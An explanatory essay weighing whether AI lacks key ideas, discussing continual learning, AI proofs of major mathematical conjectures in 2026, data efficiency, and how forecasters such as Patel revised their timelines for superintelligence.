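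The decisive work may also look like a few obscure papers until shortly before it succeeds. In 2018, few people outside the field had heard of language models like the first GPT, and seven years later such models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A sceptic can reply that the standard way to train neural networks dates from 1970 and didn't transform image recognition until 2012. These waits of seven and 42 years differ mainly because of where each person starts counting. If the first version of a breakthrough would look like hundreds of other small results, a reader can't easily tell from papers that the breakthrough is far away.

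### Continual learning

A system with continual learning would keep learning from experience after training, without losing its earlier skills. Companies generally fix a language model's parameters before releasing it. The model can use whatever is in its context, the text it is currently working with, but it starts the next conversation with the same parameters.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 essay that language models' inability to learn on the job was a serious bottleneck. Employees become useful largely by learning what their employer wants and correcting their own mistakes over months. Patel compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No beginner could play well from such notes, however good they were.

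In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, but according to Patel it "can't be my video editor".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more optimistic in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He suggested that continual learning might not be a barrier, and saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He knows about unpublished work, which gives his forecast some weight, but he also has reasons to sound confident because his company needs investors. The forecast also implies that Anthropic hadn't yet solved the problem.

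Public research has had partial success with continual learning. In 2025, a group at MIT described SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training material about a new text and then updates its parameters. The model later answered 47.0% of questions about a passage correctly without being shown the passage again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it got worse at earlier passages as it learned more, so SEAL is a weak version of continual learning in Benson-Tilsen's sense.

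The main alternative is to keep the parameters fixed and give the model a longer context and a store of notes. Suppose an office worker reads and hears 5,000 words an hour. That is 800,000 words in a 160-hour month, or about a million tokens, which some models can already process at once. A year comes to almost 10 million words, so the model would need a much longer context or good notes on what mattered.

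Notes work well for facts, such as which customers pay late. An employer can read and correct them, and adding one doesn't damage the model's other skills. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, which was the point of Patel's saxophone example. The model must also realise at the time what will matter later.

A model that keeps excellent notes might learn an office's procedures and still be able to follow them a year later, without any change to its parameters. Whether that would solve continual learning depends on whether the term is defined by what a system can do or by updates to its parameters. Under either definition, a breakthrough in updating parameters would have turned out to be unnecessary for learning the office's procedures.

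Companies may also have practical reasons not to update a model's parameters for each customer. They would have to store and run a separate version for each one, and what a version had learned might be lost when a better model came out a few months later. Small additions such as LoRA would reduce the first problem but not the second. The absence of such a product is therefore weaker evidence that nobody could build one.

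Slow learning would be a more basic obstacle. If an assistant learned a hundred times more slowly than a person, it would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a new colleague learns from five or ten. Lasting updates would be of little use without better sample efficiency, so two breakthroughs may be missing.

How well the three premises hold for continual learning depends partly on the goal. Continual learning isn't necessary for solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics, since models without it have done so. It is much more plausibly necessary for doing the job of a video editor who works with the same client for months.

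There is good evidence that no publicly available model can learn a job the way an employee does. Such a model would be extremely valuable, so its owner would want to sell it, and customers would soon notice the difference. A lack of published results is weaker evidence about models that companies haven't released, because the method behind reasoning models stayed out of the open literature for between four and 14 months.

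The premise that nobody is close has the least support. SEAL's forgetting was a serious flaw in one method in 2025, and it doesn't justify predicting that a solution will take decades. Amodei's forecast of a year or two doesn't have much public evidence either.

### Three predictions from 2025

In the debate with Demski, Benson-Tilsen said that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't produce many interesting mathematical concepts, do insightful science unaided, or match then-current models using 300 times less data. Predictions like these are more useful than a general claim that ideas are missing, because a model's success can refute them. Only about a year and a half had passed by December 2026, so a lack of success couldn't yet confirm them.

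### Proving theorems and forming concepts

Mathematics changed faster after the debate than almost anyone expected. In 2025, Demski found that language models made basic mistakes when a question differed from the textbook examples, and that their proofs of new theorems often assumed what they were supposed to prove. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, recalls giving talks as late as January 2026 that said AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. The rest of the year went as follows:

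| Month in 2026 | What AI did |
|---|---|
| May | Disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture |
| July | Found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| September | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| October | Settled hundreds of other open questions and proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis |
| November | Proved the Riemann hypothesis |

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to any point stays close to the number predicted from their average frequency. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code and also covered a broader version of the hypothesis. By the next day, the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed the logic with several checking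 programs and found that the code stated the real hypothesis.

This refutes any claim that current AI can't prove deep theorems, but Benson-Tilsen's prediction was about concepts. A proof settles whether a statement is true, whereas a concept gives mathematicians something new to make statements about. For example, the rotations of a cube and the integers under addition are both groups, so a theorem about groups applies to both.

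Nobody knows yet whether the Riemann proof contains a concept of that kind, because nobody has read it through. Alpöge first said a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is 60,000 pages. Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take more than eight years. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

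The October proof of the weaker version is a better place to look. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says human experts have unpacked it and quotes a mathematician who called the implications "staggering". But a result can have enormous implications without introducing a new concept.

Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the philosopher Toby Ord saw very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. This supports Benson-Tilsen's prediction, but it is an argument from silence, which is weaker for concepts than for theorems. Lean can check a theorem in a day, but mathematicians discover that a concept is valuable by using it. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discussed in an interview with Patel how this can take a century. Patel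 and the mathematician Terence Tao have also discussed how anyone would spot a new unifying concept among large amounts of poor AI output.

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability that AI has already produced an important new concept. If there is only a 20% chance that people would have recognised it by now, hearing of no such concept lowers the reader's probability only to 26%. Benson-Tilsen's prediction is safer than this calculation suggests, because it concerned many concepts, and people would be less likely to overlook all of them. Judging by the public record, the prediction has held so far.

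That could change as people study the proofs. Tao wants mathematicians to spend less effort on being first and more on digesting results, until each has "its right proof rather than its first proof". If they do this for the Riemann hypothesis, they may find useful concepts that were already in the code, and would then have to decide who thought of them. Alpöge, who worked on the proof with Claude, said it "far outpaced me near the finish line", which doesn't settle who contributed what before that.

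De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that the AI's result isn't a proof, because a proof must give people insight. This is a proposal about how to use the word "proof". The hypothesis is true whichever definition is used, and hundreds of theorems that depended on it are now established. Their argument does identify something mathematicians still lack, which is the understanding they hoped the answer would bring.

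### Science without help

The second prediction is harder to score because "insightful" has no agreed test. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) argued that anyone can produce a correct new result by combining a few known facts, but finding an important one is hard, and researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion. It therefore predicted that experts would disagree for years about whether AI's work was groundbreaking or obvious.

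If mathematics counts as science, AI has come close to meeting the "unaided" part. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, wrote in September that AI systems were autonomously resolving major open questions. But De Toffoli and Duede describe a heated dispute over how much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof.

There is less evidence of unaided work in the experimental sciences, where no program can check a claim as Lean checks a proof. Someone has to run the experiment, and others have to repeat it. Machine learning is the easiest of these fields to automate because its experiments run on computers. Even there, most of CodeScientist's claimed discoveries failed review, though that was a 2025 system. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but people still supervised the work and led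 most of it.

The prediction failed within a year if disproving an 80-year-old conjecture counts as insightful science, but it still stands if insightful science requires a new explanation of something in nature, reached without human help. Benson-Tilsen did not define the terms narrowly enough in 2025 for the record to show whether the prediction failed.

### The same abilities from less data

Meta trained Llama 3.1 (2024) on about 15 trillion word pieces, so 300 times less would be 50 billion. In 2023, the BabyLM entrant ELC-BERT had already exceeded this reduction on one narrow test, matching Llama 2 on grammar with about 20,000 times less text. The prediction is only interesting if the new model must also match the old one in general knowledge, reasoning and programming, where the BabyLM models were far behind.

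Most published estimates of efficiency measure how much computation a model needs, not how much text. Patel and Han found that newer datasets and designs greatly reduced the computation needed for a given performance, but a model can need less computation and still need as much text. Developers can also use more computation to make do with less text. ELC-BERT, for example, was trained on the same text hundreds of times.

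Counting the data is difficult too. According to Patel, the main improvements in public training data have come from better filtering and from text that other models wrote. If a program picks the best 50 billion tokens out of 15 trillion, the model trains on 1/300 as much text, but its developer still needed the whole collection. If a larger model wrote the 50 billion, that model's training data contributed indirectly. Benson-Tilsen compared models with people, who get neither kind of help, so a fair test would count all the text that went into the filter and the larger model.

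BabyLM's results give no sign that the third prediction has failed, but they are weak evidence about what a large company could do. A company that succeeded might also keep the method secret.

### Why Patel changed his forecast

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

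The main reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has mostly proved theorems and found counterexamples, but thinks this limitation matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians value a theorem largely for the ideas that come with it. AI companies mainly want changes that make training cheaper or models better, whether or not anyone understands why they work. They can test a change quickly by measuring the model's loss.

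Patel also thinks that much of AI research is connecting known ideas and trying them persistently, which current models do well. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since they already knew about attention. AI already seems to be speeding up the work. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

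Eleven days after the essay, Patel was still saying that models lacked basic learning abilities, and had not concluded that anyone had achieved continual learning. But Patel's view of the third premise had changed, because a model that can't learn on the job may still help researchers build one that can. Demski made much the same argument in 2025, before AI had solved any of the problems in the table.

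Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work, since a system can improve on a badly chosen measure without becoming more capable. Patel replied that loss on unseen text is already a good measure, and suggested others, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel added that AI improvements made for one task tend to help with others, as when the transformer, invented for translation, also proved good at generating images.

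The suggested tests would measure some of the missing abilities directly. Loss on unseen text might not measure them, because companies have been lowering it for years and, by Patel's own account, their models still don't learn as people do. If research agents improve only what companies already measure, they could make models much better at many tasks without making them learn as people do. Benson-Tilsen made a similar point in 2025, asking what good it would do to work three times faster on the wrong thing.

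Benson-Tilsen would probably also read the results in mathematics differently. In the debate, Benson-Tilsen said that when a language model does something impressive, people should conclude partly that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. On this reading, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly shows that a system can prove it without being able to learn a video editor's job. Patel can accept that and still expect the same systems to transform AI research, if AI research is more like proving theorems than like learning a video editor's job.

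Forecasters who know about all these results still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game shop. A system that could learn each new game in about as many hours as a person needs would be better evidence about the missing learning abilities than a proof of another famous theorem.
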